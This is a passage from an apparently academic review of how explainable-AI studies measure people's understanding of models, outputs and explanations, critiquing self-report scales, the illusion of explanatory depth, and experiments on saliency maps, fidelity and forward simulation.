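The person with the chart likes it but has no idea how the system works, while the person with the formula finds it curt and incomplete but says they understand the system. The chart scores 14 to the formula's 5 on the three items purely about the explanation, but 1 to the formula's 5 on the item about understanding. A study that reported only the totals would show no difference between the two.

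Researchers classify the scale differently. Schrills et al. (2024) cite it as an example of evaluating explanations directly rather than asking about people's experience of the system. Speith and Langer (2023), in *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, place it under both explanatory information and understanding, because some items concern the information and others concern what the person understood about the system. Their classification fits the table better, although it doesn't separate the model from the output.

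None of the eight items is about whether the person understands a particular output. Six describe the explanation as one of how the system works. That description fits the formula but not the chart, which only shows where April's 17 points came from. If April rates the chart as complete, she may well mean that it accounts for her score.

The item on understanding also combines two claims, that the person understands the system and that the explanation is why. The developer who wrote the scoring rule could reasonably disagree with the item because he learned nothing from the chart, and his low rating would look like a failure to understand. Asking people to rate their understanding before and after the explanation would avoid this.

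Hoffman and colleagues left a blank in each item for the name of the "software, algorithm, tool", and what researchers put there can change what the item asks about. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) uses "the trained model", which is clear. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) uses "the machine learner", which could mean the trained model or the procedure that trained it. Its version of the last item also asks whether the explanation shows how trustworthy the learner is as a whole, whereas the original asks about when to trust it.

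### Items about understanding alone

Stumpf and colleagues consider scales for self-reported understanding underexplored. They quote items from earlier studies, such as "I understand the admission algorithm" and "I can predict how the model will behave".

Both items refer to the model, but only the second specifies what the person should be able to do with it. An applicant who knows that the system counts experience and test marks, but not how many points it gives for each, might rate the first item 4 and the second 2. The careers consultant who can predict results without knowing the rule might rate them 2 and 4. Both people average 3, even though the applicant can describe the system and the consultant can predict its results.

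Neither item covers the output or the explanation, even though the seminar's definition of perceived understanding includes both. April knows where her 17 points came from but would have no item for reporting it. She might rate the first item 5 to mean that she understands her own rejection, and the researchers would count this as understanding of the algorithm. Stumpf and colleagues recommend analysing questions individually as well as in aggregate, which would at least keep her answer separate from the one about prediction.

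### What validation has established

Hoffman and colleagues began validating their scale by asking 35 people at a meeting of XAI researchers whether each draft item was essential, useful or unnecessary. They cite 0.50 as the minimum average for their index of agreement. The average was 0.60 among computer scientists but 0.43 among participants with doctorates. Hoffman and colleagues accepted the whole range as reasonably high agreement.

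In the draft that these experts judged, the first item was "I understand this explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works". The printed item begins "From the explanation, I understand how", so it is about understanding the system. April could give the draft item a 5, because she can read her chart well, and the printed one a 2. The account of the validation does not mention the change.

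Eight volunteers then used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasting and directions on a phone. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30. The difference was large but, with so few people, only marginally significant. Eight items rated from 1 to 5 can add up to at most 40, so these averages must come from a different version of the scale or a different way of scoring it.

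Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the scale was valid, but Baer and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it "has not been psychometrically validated" and reported their adapted items one by one. The 2018 evidence is closer to a promising pilot than to a validation. It also includes a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86, a high score on a measure of how closely people's answers to different items are related. But answers can be related even when the items ask about different things, for example if people who like an explanation also tend to feel that they understand the system. Factor analysis, which looks for groups of items within a scale, would be a better test, but the 2018 paper reports none.

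Other scales vary in how much they have been tested. According to *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024), the ten-item System Causability Scale is based on one small pilot study in medicine. *Development of a Human-Centred Psychometric Test* (2023) describes a questionnaire for explanation methods that its developers checked with factor analysis and alpha, and by comparing people's answers with quantitative metrics. The scale in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) covers only input features, so a high score clearly means that people find the feature itself understandable, whatever the model does with it.

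Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, describe in unusual detail how they built a scale for how predictable a system seems. They started with 60 items, had six experts rate them, tried them out on 25 crowd workers, and gave 200 people the 12 that remained. Each person saw one of five versions of a fictional program that sorted coloured shapes. Some versions were less consistent or came with fewer examples, and ratings differed across the versions, as they should. They kept six items, and factor analysis supported treating these as one scale.

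Even so, one of the six items, "I can tell the reasons for the system's decisions", is about why outputs occur. The other five are about patterns or what the system will do. A person could see a regular pattern in a system's behaviour without knowing the reason for it. In the sample, people who agreed with one kind of item mostly agreed with the other, so there were no statistical grounds for separating the two kinds.

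#### Whether people separate the system from its explanations

Sorting questionnaire items by what they ask about helps only if the people answering make the same distinction. Stumpf and colleagues suggest that questions about self-reported trust may suit only experts, because laypeople "might not distinguish between the system and its individual explanations". This concern applies just as much to questions about understanding.

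Some indirect evidence supports the concern. In Baer and colleagues' study, five ratings adapted from Hoffman's scale had correlations of 0.65 to 0.83 with each other, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) reports a similar pattern across 30 scenarios, with ratings of completeness, trust, fairness and most other qualities staying close to one another. Correlations alone can't show whether participants formed one overall impression and repeated it, or whether the qualities really are related, for example because a complete explanation helps people understand a system.

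People don't always give every item the same answer. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) compares two ways of helping people whose questions go beyond what an explanation can support. One only states the limit, and the other also directs them to information that answers the question. For feature-importance explanations, the second improved ratings of whether there was enough detail, but ratings of how easy the explanation was to understand did not differ significantly. Both ratings are about the explanation, so this doesn't show that people can separate the explanation from the system. A direct test would improve the explanation of one output without adding information about the model, then check whether ratings of understanding the model stayed the same.

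### The illusion of explanatory depth

A clearly worded item can still get an inaccurate answer. Most people think they know how a bicycle works until someone asks them to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil found this overconfidence with everyday objects and called it the illusion of explanatory depth. People rated their own understanding lower after having to explain how an object works. The illusion is stronger for mechanisms than for facts or procedures. One reason is that people who can name the parts of a device mistake this for knowing how the parts work together. Another is that people find it hard to imagine what a complete explanation of a mechanism would contain, whereas they can easily tell whether they know the capital of France.

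Feature attributions seem likely to encourage the illusion, since they show the parts of a decision but not how those parts interact. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested this with a fictional lending platform. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests with a model's estimate of each borrower's risk of default. Coloured cells showed how much each feature raised or lowered the estimate. The model combined 100 decision trees, so nobody could simply read off its rule.

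Chromik and colleagues supervised 40 participants by video and recruited another 107 online. Everyone repeatedly rated their understanding of the model on a scale from 1 to 7 that the researchers had explained. A 1 meant being able to name the features, a 4 meant knowing their relative importance, and a 7 meant knowing the effects of individual values and how they interact.

| When participants rated their understanding | Online (107) | Supervised (40) |
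|---|---|---|
| After seeing the model's estimates without explanations | 4.33 | Not asked |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After a test of eight questions about the model's estimates | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The test consisted mostly of forward simulation. Online participants got 2.66 of the eight questions right on average and supervised participants 2.85, compared with 1.86 for guessing. 72 per cent of the online group and 63 per cent of the supervised group gave lower ratings after seeing their results than they had after exploring the explanations.

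Chromik and colleagues conclude that the participants had the illusion. The supervised group fits that conclusion best, because its ratings fell significantly when people had to explain their understanding in words, as in the original experiments. The online group's ratings hardly changed until people learned that they had failed most of the test. Those participants had been overconfident, but bad marks would lower most people's self-ratings in any subject.

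The explanations may not have caused most of the overconfidence either. The online group rated its understanding at 4.33 before seeing any explanation, so on average people already claimed to know which features mattered more than others. The explanations raised that rating by 0.42. No group took the test without explanations, so the study cannot show how far ratings would have fallen in such a group. The online group's final rating was 3.64, lower than its first. These people are unlikely to have known less about the model after half an hour with it. They had probably learned how much there was to know, and if so, the same rating reflected more understanding at the end than at the beginning, even though the definitions were fixed.

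The study used one lending scenario and mostly well-educated people without expertise in AI, so replications would be valuable. At the seminar that Stumpf and colleagues documented, Nava Tintarev of Maastricht University said that XAI has few replication studies of any kind. A second experiment by Schuff and colleagues addresses the same question as Chromik's study with a different design. They showed 200 people a program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative, had them predict its labels for new sentences, and then asked how predictable it seemed. For some participants, the researchers had added random noise to the program. Those participants made significantly worse predictions but did not rate the program as less predictable.

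With the coloured shapes, ratings had depended on how predictable the program was. Schuff and colleagues suggest that the illusion of explanatory depth may account for the difference. Anyone can tell whether a review is positive, so participants may have mistaken their own judgment of the sentence for knowledge of the program. They had no reason to make that mistake with coloured shapes. Schuff and colleagues did not test this hypothesis, and the two experiments also differed in other ways.

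### What self-reports are good for

The evidence against using ratings as a substitute for tests is strong. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had 189 people choose the best age at which to claim US retirement benefits in a series of invented cases. After each practice case, a third of them got an explanation with real information, a third got an empty one that told them nothing new, and a third got none. The useful explanations led to significantly smaller errors in a later test than the empty ones did, but people found both equally satisfying. A company that chose between the two by satisfaction could just as easily pick the empty one. (The test asked for the best age, which was also the system's answer. It therefore could not separate understanding of the system from understanding of retirement benefits.)

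Similarly, in Schuff and colleagues' study with the restaurant reviews, people who saw the importance of words as a heatmap rated the program as more predictable than people who saw it as bars, but the format made no significant difference to their predictions. Across all participants, the correlation between ratings and correct predictions was only 0.05. In a statistical model that adjusted for trust and other factors, higher ratings were associated with somewhat better predictions, so the ratings may contain some information about people's ability to predict the program. But relying on them to judge an individual would be risky. Baer and colleagues also found only weak correlations between ratings and prediction accuracy.

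Self-reports are still useful. The best way to find out whether April finds her explanation satisfying is to ask her. How well people think they understand a system also matters, because they decide whether to use it based on what they think they know. Schuff and colleagues compare this with a study of teaching by Deslauriers and colleagues, in which students learned more from active classes than from lectures but felt they had learned less. A test alone would have shown that the active classes worked, but not that students might come to dislike them.

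Comparing ratings with tests can also reveal overconfidence and underconfidence. Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring both because an overconfident person may rely on a system too much and an underconfident one too little. The comparison is easiest when both numbers have the same unit. A rating of 6 out of 7 is hard to compare with a score of 5 out of 10 because nobody knows which test score a rating of 6 corresponds to. If a hiring manager says she will correctly predict eight of the next ten decisions and gets five right, she has overestimated herself by three.

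### Naming the object in an item

For such a comparison to work, the rating and the test must also concern the same object. Here are three items for the scoring system, each of which a researcher could pair with a test question:

- "I know why the system gave April 17 points." (output)
- "I could work out whether the system would invite an applicant I have not seen before." (model)
- "I know what each bar in this chart stands for." (explanation)

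Each of these items names one object in words a participant would use and states what the person knows or could do, while "I understand the system" does neither. If an item has a blank for the system's name, the published study should report the words that filled it. Scores for the output, the model and the explanation should stay separate, since averaging them would have the same fault as the total of 25.

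Precise wording matters even more when a study gives people an explanation of an explanation. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that explanations written by a language model raised perceived understanding and perceived trust among 128 people looking at XAI visualizations. A participant could feel that they understand the text, the visualization it describes, the output that the visualization explains, or the model that produced the output.

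Researchers can check how people interpret an item before using it. Schuff and colleagues had crowd workers rephrase each draft item in their own words and explain how they chose their answer. After the first round, the researchers dropped 15 of 40 items. If April rephrases an item about the model as "I know why I didn't get an interview", she has read it as a question about her output, and the item needs rewording.

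## Experiments on explanation quality and understanding

A rating shows what people believe about their own understanding. Researchers have to set them a task to find out what they can do with it. Their performance on the task is their demonstrated understanding, which much of the literature calls "objective understanding". Some researchers have collected ratings, task results and fidelity scores for the same explanations, and their data can be used to check whether one measure can replace another.

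*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 papers that tested explanations on people, cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2020) as evidence that people may prefer different explanations in a simulated task and in a real application. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested saliency maps, which are heatmaps for images. The maps helped people learn some of the image features that a network responded to, but barely helped them predict its outputs for new images.

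Colin and colleagues (2022) had people study saliency maps alongside a model's outputs and then predict its outputs for new images. According to Baer and colleagues, this experiment showed no clear link between the maps' scores on fidelity metrics and people's predictions. On some datasets, people predicted worse with maps that scored better, possibly because those maps were more complex. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of studies on saliency maps, adds that a control group shown maps unrelated to the model predicted its outputs less well than people who saw no maps.

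### Explanations of known fidelity

Explanation methods differ in the appearance and complexity of their maps as well as in fidelity, so a comparison of methods, such as Colin's, can't isolate the effect of fidelity. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by creating their own explanations and changing only the location they highlighted.

Their 200 participants looked at curves of 200 points that wandered up and down at random. The researchers had added a peak or a valley, 30 points wide, at a random place in each curve. A simulated AI put curves with an added peak in class A and curves with an added valley in class B. The random wandering produced peaks and valleys of similar size, so the added one was hard to pick out by eye. A heatmap over the curve showed which points the AI had used, but not whether they formed a peak or a valley, so participants could not tell the class from the colours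 alone.

The heatmap marked the added feature correctly for about a quarter of the participants. For the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of the highlighted area lay on the feature. They set this overlap, the explanation's fidelity, in advance, so they did not have to estimate it. Everyone practised predicting the AI's classification of 20 curves, seeing the answer after each one, and then predicted 20 more without feedback. Half the curves belonged to each class, so guessing would give a score of about .50. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used.

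| Overlap of heatmap and feature | Participants | Mean prediction accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

Both tasks concern the model, but predicting a classification and stating the rule behind it are different abilities, and the results show how much performance on them can differ.

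#### A threshold, or a floor

For each pair of groups, Baer and colleagues tested whether accuracy fell significantly and whether they could rule out a fall of ten percentage points or more (ten points is two extra errors in 20 predictions). Accuracy was significantly lower at 70 and 55 per cent overlap than at 100, by 14.6 and 16.5 points respectively. Between 70 and 55 per cent it fell by only 1.9 points, and they could rule out a fall of ten or more. They conclude that there is probably a threshold between 100 and 70 per cent, below which further errors in the explanation make little difference.

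The results fit a threshold, but they may also have occurred simply because people at 70 per cent overlap were already close to guessing, which left their accuracy almost no room to fall. If accuracy had kept dropping at the same rate, it would have reached .47 at 55 per cent, which is below chance. The experiment shows that the heatmaps had lost most of their value for this task by 70 per cent, but it can't show whether fidelity would still matter below that level in an easier task.

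The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive. Accuracy was 6.6 points lower at 85, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher, so the true effect could be nothing or almost three extra errors in 20. An answer would be most useful in this range, because Baer and colleagues think differences of this size are plausible between real explanation methods. With as much variation as these two groups showed, the researchers would have needed roughly 125 people in each group, rather than 51, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of 6.6 points.

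Participants also differed in ways the averages don't show. With fully correct heatmaps, fewer than half of the participants (23 of 51) got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, while many others stayed near chance. At 70 and 55 per cent fidelity, nobody got more than 15 right. Lower fidelity mainly reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI.

#### Predicting without knowing the rule

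Only 14 of the 51 people with fully correct heatmaps named the right rule. Among the 23 who predicted well, 12 named the right rule, nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. The number of people judged to understand the model would therefore be 23 if a study tested only prediction and 14 if it tested only explanation.

Some of the nine may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words, since the shape of an abstract curve is hard to describe. The coding was also sometimes generous, as a brief mention of "peaks" could count as correct. This might help to explain why only eight of the 17 people who named the rule in the group with 85 per cent overlap predicted well.

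Participants with displaced heatmaps could also describe exactly what they had seen and still be wrong about the AI. A heatmap that covers little more than half of a peak mostly shows a slope, and some people concluded that the AI looked at trends. Like the careful reader of April's false bar chart, they understood the explanation and misunderstood the model because of it. Another 23 people across the four groups described only the coloured regions and did not mention the curve. They may not have understood what the heatmap was for, but the experiment did not test that separately.

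#### When ratings tracked predictions

In the group with fully correct heatmaps, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 40 per cent of the group with 70 per cent overlap and 37 per cent of the group with 55 per cent overlap, although hardly anyone in those two groups could predict the AI. Ratings and predictions were related only when the heatmaps were fully correct, with correlations from 0.28 to 0.43 depending on the item. In the other groups, most correlations were close to zero.

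Part of this is to be expected. People who guess on all 20 curves will score .50 on average, with a standard deviation of about .11 from luck alone. At 55 per cent overlap, the observed standard deviation was .125, so the differences between participants were mostly luck, and even honest ratings can't correlate with luck. The 85 per cent group is better evidence that ratings can fail, because its scores varied more and some participants predicted well, yet most of the correlations were still near zero.

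Baer and colleagues also split the group with fully correct heatmaps by how accurately people had predicted. Ratings were weakly to moderately related to accuracy among the 23 who did well and unrelated to it among the other 28. If this holds up, ratings are least informative about the people who failed to understand, whom researchers most need to identify. However, the groups were small, and splitting people by accuracy makes its correlation with ratings hard to interpret.

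#### Limits of the experiment

The researchers wrote the rule and simulated an AI that never made a mistake, instead of using a trained model, so a correct heatmap was always accurate for both the AI and the task. They tested one format, a heatmap over a curve, with one kind of error, a sideways shift. Overlap with a known region also has no fixed relation to metrics that measure how a model's score changes when features are removed, so a method that gets 0.85 on such a metric does not correspond to the group with 85 per cent overlap.

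Because every participant saw a heatmap and no group saw only the curves, the experiment cannot show whether the heatmaps at 55 per cent overlap were useless or harmful. They may have given people no useful information, or they may have drawn attention away from a feature that some would have found on their own. Colin's control group, which saw unrelated maps, suggests that harm is possible, at least with images.

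### Forward simulation and its limits

Baer's prediction task is a form of forward simulation, one of the most prominent tests of demonstrated understanding in Rong's survey. It measures different things depending on whether people can see an explanation while they predict.

Suppose a researcher shows participants an accurate bar chart for Ben, with 14 points for experience and 5 for the test, and asks whether the system will invite him. Anyone who knows the threshold of 20 can add up the bars and answer no, without knowing how many points a year of experience is worth. If the researcher removes the chart and gives only Ben's seven years of experience and five test marks, participants need to know how the system converts these into points. Both tests are forward simulation, but the first mostly tests whether people can read the explanation, while the second tests what they have learned about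 the model.

Baer's participants could see the heatmap throughout. It didn't show the class, so they still had to work that out themselves. But Baer and colleagues accept that people who predicted well and named the wrong feature may have learned to use the heatmap without accurately understanding the AI's rule.

People can also predict a model's output from what they know about the world. If an image classifier is right nine times out of ten, someone who has never seen an explanation can predict its output just as often by naming the object in the picture. To avoid this, Baer and colleagues used abstract curves. Another solution is to ask about the cases the model gets wrong, a task that Rong and colleagues call failure prediction.

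Forward simulation can also be too hard. Rong and colleagues cite Lipton's argument that it is a reasonable measure only when the model is simple enough for a person to grasp. For larger models, they list narrower tasks. In a feature importance query, people state which features the model uses. In a marginal effects query, they state how a change in one feature would affect the output. April may know that another year of experience would raise her score but not by how much. She would pass a marginal effects query and fail forward simulation, so a study that used only forward simulation would miss what she knows about the model.

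### Ratings, tasks and metrics for the same saliency maps

The heatmaps in Baer's experiment did not come from a real explanation method. Kares and colleagues (2025), whose study Baer and colleagues cite, compared heatmaps from three real methods on photographs: Grad-CAM, LIME and guided backpropagation. The guided backpropagation maps mostly highlight edges. The study's final sample was 168 people with degrees, recruited as graduates in information or communication technology, and each saw maps from only one method.

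In each of 12 rounds, participants looked at three photographs of one class, such as ostriches, with their saliency maps. They estimated what percentage of that class the network classified correctly and predicted which of six further photographs it would get right. At the end they rated their satisfaction with the explanations and their trust in the maps and the network. The researchers also computed seven metrics for the maps, four of which are in the table. Deletion tracks the network's confidence as a program blacks out the most important pixels first, and insertion tracks it as the program adds them to a blurred image. Monotonicity checks whether confidence rises in step with the importance of the pixels added.

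| Measure | What it is about | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | Explanation and model | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy | Model | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong predictions for new photographs | Model | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion (low is good) | Fidelity of the explanation | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
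| Insertion (high is good) | Fidelity of the explanation | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Monotonicity (high is good) | Fidelity of the explanation | 0.734 | 0.830 | 0.486 |
| Share of the map on the object (high is good) | Plausibility of the explanation | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

The three kinds of measure gave different results about which method was best. Ratings of satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between methods. People estimated accuracy best and made the fewest wrong predictions with Grad-CAM, though the difference in wrong predictions was significant only in comparison with LIME. Guided backpropagation came first on four of the seven metrics, so a developer who relied on those metrics would have chosen a method that helped people less than Grad-CAM did.

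The metrics also gave conflicting results. Grad-CAM scored best on insertion, and people also did best with it. This match is weak evidence that insertion predicts human performance, because with only three methods, a random choice would match the human results a third of the time.

The researchers also checked whether people made better estimates for photographs whose maps scored better. With LIME, better deletion scores went with better estimates, but better insertion scores went with worse ones, although both metrics are supposed to measure fidelity. These associations are based on only 12 classes of photograph. The analysis accounted for differences between participants but not for some classes being harder to judge than others, so it probably overstates how certain the associations are.

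Grad-CAM's advantage was also small, at two or three points on errors of around 20. Nobody did the tasks without maps, so the results show how the three methods rank but not whether any of them helped.

### Choosing, predicting and correcting

Three other studies report "objective understanding" from tasks that have little in common. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, asked people to choose the best of three image classifiers from their explanations. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, had people predict a model's output before and after they learned about the model. Waterschoot and Tintarev (2025), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, combined three tasks about a system that recommends restaurants to groups.

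| Study | What success shows about the output | About the model | About the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Nothing, since all three classifiers gave the same outputs | Ability to pick the most accurate classifier, in cases chosen to make this possible | Ability to recognise what the researchers consider a reasonable explanation |
| Mindlin and colleagues | Nothing directly | Ability to predict it for cases close to those explained | Nothing directly |
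| Waterschoot and Tintarev | Some knowledge of what would have changed it | Ability to apply its rule to new groups | Nothing directly |

#### The best of three classifiers

Zhang and colleagues tested whether their chatbot, which answers questions about feature attributions, helped people who were not AI experts. Their three classifiers had accuracies of 84.1, 71.6 and 56.5 per cent, but all gave the same output for the test images, so participants could tell them apart only by their explanations. Of the 60 participants, 20 talked to the new chatbot, 20 talked to an existing model, LLaVA-1.5, and 20 spent 15 minutes reading about the explanations. Each participant chose among the classifiers five times beforehand and five times afterwards, giving 100 choices per group each time. The number of correct choices rose from 46 to 67 with the new chatbot, from 46 to 54 with LLaVA-1.5 and from 45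 to 47 with reading.

The researchers describe the score as a measure of how well participants understood the explanations, and they selected the images for that purpose. They used only images for which the more accurate classifiers had the more "reasonable" explanations, meaning ones that highlighted features unique to the class and avoided irrelevant ones. A participant could therefore succeed by preferring whichever heatmap stayed on the animal. This takes some ability to read a heatmap, but judging by plausibility would mislead people whenever an accurate classifier had an odd-looking explanation. The chatbot may have taught people which heatmaps to prefer rather than how attributions work.

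The results for one method, Integrated Gradients, point to the same problem. Before the conversations, the 15 people who saw its explanations chose correctly in only 16 of 75 cases, fewer than the 25 or so expected from guessing. They seem to have found the heatmaps of the worse classifiers more convincing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some methods produce more intuitive explanations than others, which is probably true, but a less intuitive explanation isn't necessarily less accurate. Each combination of method and group had only five people, so the figures for single methods are very rough.

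#### A model before and after a dialogue

Mindlin and colleagues used a model that classifies people by whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. Participants first made predictions from their own knowledge, which measured how well they could do by intuition alone. In the learning phase, they saw the model's predictions with explanations. One group read all the explanations in a report, and the other obtained them by choosing questions from a list. Both groups then predicted the model's outputs for the original cases again, this time without explanations. This avoids the problem of the visible chart, so the score is better evidence of how well participants understood the model than Baer's is.

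People who chose their own questions did significantly better in the final test than people who read the report. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought they understood, so the benefit would not have shown up in ratings alone. They also did not differ in a second prediction test, which followed each explanation during the learning phase. The cases in the learning phase were altered versions of those in the final test, so the results give little evidence of how well people could predict the model's output for someone quite different.

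The analysis includes only 107 of the 200 participants. Mindlin and colleagues removed people who did not finish, rushed or failed attention checks, which is common in online research. They also removed people who justified their final answers by "Work Life Balance", a random feature that had no effect on the model and that the explanations always ranked as least important. These people may have been careless, or they may have misunderstood the model, which is the kind of failure the study was meant to count. If more people who misunderstood the model were removed from one group than from the other, the comparison would be biased.

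#### A restaurant for five friends

Waterschoot, Tintarev and two colleagues showed 271 people tables in which five friends had rated ten restaurants. For each participant, the system followed one rule throughout, recommending either the restaurant with the highest total rating, the one whose lowest rating was highest ("least misery"), or the one with the most ratings above three. A third of the participants got no explanation, a third got a sentence, and a third got the sentence with a bar chart. After six practice cases, everyone answered two questions of each kind below.

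| Task | No explanation | Sentence | Sentence and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the recommendation for a new group | .73 | .81 | .74 |
| Choose a change that would alter a recommendation | .52 | .54 | .53 |
| Judge whether a recommendation is correct | .82 | .91 | .84 |

The researchers averaged the six answers into one score for objective understanding and found that the explanations had no significant effect on it. They suggest that people without an explanation could already work out the rule from the ratings and recommendations. That seems likely for such simple rules, but working out how a deep network reaches its outputs would be much harder, so the result is weak evidence about explanations in general.

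All three tasks require people to know the rule, so they measure understanding of the model, although altering a recommendation also measures understanding of the output to some extent. The scores are not directly comparable, because judging a recommendation is a yes-or-no question, which people will get right half the time by guessing, while the other tasks had at least four options. If people without an explanation knew the answer in some cases and guessed in the rest, a score of .73 for predicting with four options means that they knew it in 64 per cent of cases, and so does a score of .82 for judging. Judging may therefore have been no easier than predicting, despite its higher score. Altering a recommendation was harder on any calculation, probably because people had to work through the rule several times.

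Participants' ratings of their own understanding were also about the model, and they fell after the tasks, much as they did in Chromik's study. People with the least misery rule did better on the tasks than people with the rule about ratings above three, and people with the rule about totals rated their own understanding higher than people with the rule about ratings above three did. How well people understand a system depends partly on the system itself, whether or not they are given an explanation.

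### Mixed findings on demonstrated understanding

In Rong's survey, explanations mostly improved people's perceived understanding, but the findings on demonstrated understanding were mixed. The survey's table of results lists 11 papers that compared demonstrated understanding with and without explanations. Four appear only under positive effects, three only under non-positive or mixed effects, and four under both. The last four are the most useful for finding out when explanations improve demonstrated understanding, because each team obtained both kinds of result.

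| Study | Explanations helped | Explanations did not help significantly | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and Bansal | LIME with data in tables | LIME with text; two other kinds of explanation | Data type, kind of explanation |
| Arora and colleagues | Editing a text to change the output of a simple model | Predicting the output of the same model | Task |
| A study with audio | Counterfactuals with added cues | Counterfactuals alone; concepts | Kind of explanation |
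| A study with saliency maps | Detecting bias and identifying a model's strategy | Predicting failures | Purpose, and perhaps the images and models |

The clearest evidence that whether explanations help depends on the task comes from Arora and colleagues. With a simple model, explanations helped people edit a text to change the model's output, but did not significantly help them predict outputs. With BERT, a large language-processing network, explanations did not significantly help with either task.

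The experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues probably belongs with these four. Rong and colleagues list it as positive, but according to its abstract, saliency maps helped people learn about certain features and gave very limited help with predicting new outputs. Both results concern understanding of the model, but the study could be called a success for saliency maps or close to a failure, depending on which result is counted.

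Differences between tasks therefore account for some of the mixed findings, but not all of them. In Waterschoot and Tintarev's experiment, understanding scores varied a great deal between the three tasks, but the differences between people with and without explanations were small in every task.

#### Data, participants and sample size

The type of data is a strong alternative explanation. Hase and Bansal got different results for LIME on tables than on text. Based on these results, Rong and colleagues suggest that the effect of data type may not be negligible. One possible reason is that people can judge a text or photograph themselves and predict that the model will agree, so an explanation adds less.

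Differences between participants could also matter, but most of the evidence concerns outcomes other than understanding. Rong and colleagues cite a study by Paleja and colleagues in which explanations improved novices' performance when working with an AI but worsened experts' performance. Good performance doesn't necessarily mean that people understand the AI, since they can follow good advice without understanding it. Waterschoot and Tintarev did not ask how much their participants knew about AI, and Kares and colleagues recruited only graduates in a technical field, so neither study can show whether expertise mattered.

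Low statistical power, meaning a small chance of detecting a real effect, could produce mixed findings even if explanations always helped a little. Many of the results that Rong and colleagues list as non-positive are simply not statistically significant. In the restaurant experiment, people who got a sentence scored about six points higher across the six questions than people who got no explanation. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a 95 per cent interval from one point lower to 14 points higher. This result is compatible with no effect and with a benefit about as large as the gap between Baer's groups at 70 and 100 per cent overlap. If it were counted as "no effect" and a larger study's smaller but significant benefit as "positive", the two results would seem to conflict when they may not.

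These causes are hard to separate because studies usually differ in several of them at once. An experiment could give the same people two tasks on two types of data, with and without explanations, and include enough participants to detect small effects. This would be more informative than another count of papers with positive and negative results.

### Missing comparison groups

In *Position*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed 607 XAI papers with user studies and argue that the state of these studies is holding the field back. Most of the studies lacked a comparison with a baseline or with placebo explanations, which look like explanations but contain no useful information. Most also were not reproducible, did not discuss their limitations, and poorly represented real users and applications.

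The experiments above are more careful than that, but they have some of the same gaps. Of the five described in detail, only Waterschoot and Tintarev's had a group without explanations, and it was also the one in which explanations made no significant difference. Baer, Kares, Zhang and Mindlin each compared one explanation, method or format with another. As Rong and colleagues point out, such a comparison will always have a winner, but it can't show whether the winner is better than no explanation.

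Researchers can use placebo explanations to test whether people work harder or feel more confident just because they have been told something. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) reports a result like Shymanski's: useful explanations significantly improved people's performance, but surveys alone might not have shown their advantage over placebo explanations. Some of the differences between useful explanations and no explanation were not significant. A study that compares useful explanations only with placebos could therefore overstate their value, if the placebos distract people who would have done better with no explanation.

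Pičulin and colleagues also want researchers to rely less on functional evaluation. The share of XAI papers that include user studies is hard to establish. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) used search terms such as "user experiments" to narrow 18,254 papers down to 253, and found human evaluations in 128 of them, or 0.7 per cent of the original set. Since Pičulin and colleagues found 607 papers with user studies, that search probably missed many. Rong and colleagues cite a much higher figure, about 20 per cent, but it is a share of projects that evaluate explanations, not of all XAI papers.

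## Proposed frameworks and reporting forms

Researchers have responded to these problems with frameworks for sorting measures and forms for reporting them. Some frameworks separate the steps from an explanation to a goal, others the parts of an explanation, and others the uses people have for explanations. Any of them will only partly help an evaluator who wants to know whether April understood her output, the model or her bar chart.

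### Steps from explanation to goal

Speith and Langer start from the idea that explanations help people understand a system and that this understanding serves a goal. They sort evaluation methods by whether they target the explanatory information, the understanding, or the "desiderata", meaning goals such as trust. This helps evaluators find where an explanation failed. If hiring managers trust the system no more than before, a trust scale alone can't show whether the explanations were poor or the managers misunderstood them. If trust does rise, the managers may still have learned nothing, because an explanation can make an output look justified without helping anyone understand it. Speith and Langer therefore want evaluators to measure all three.

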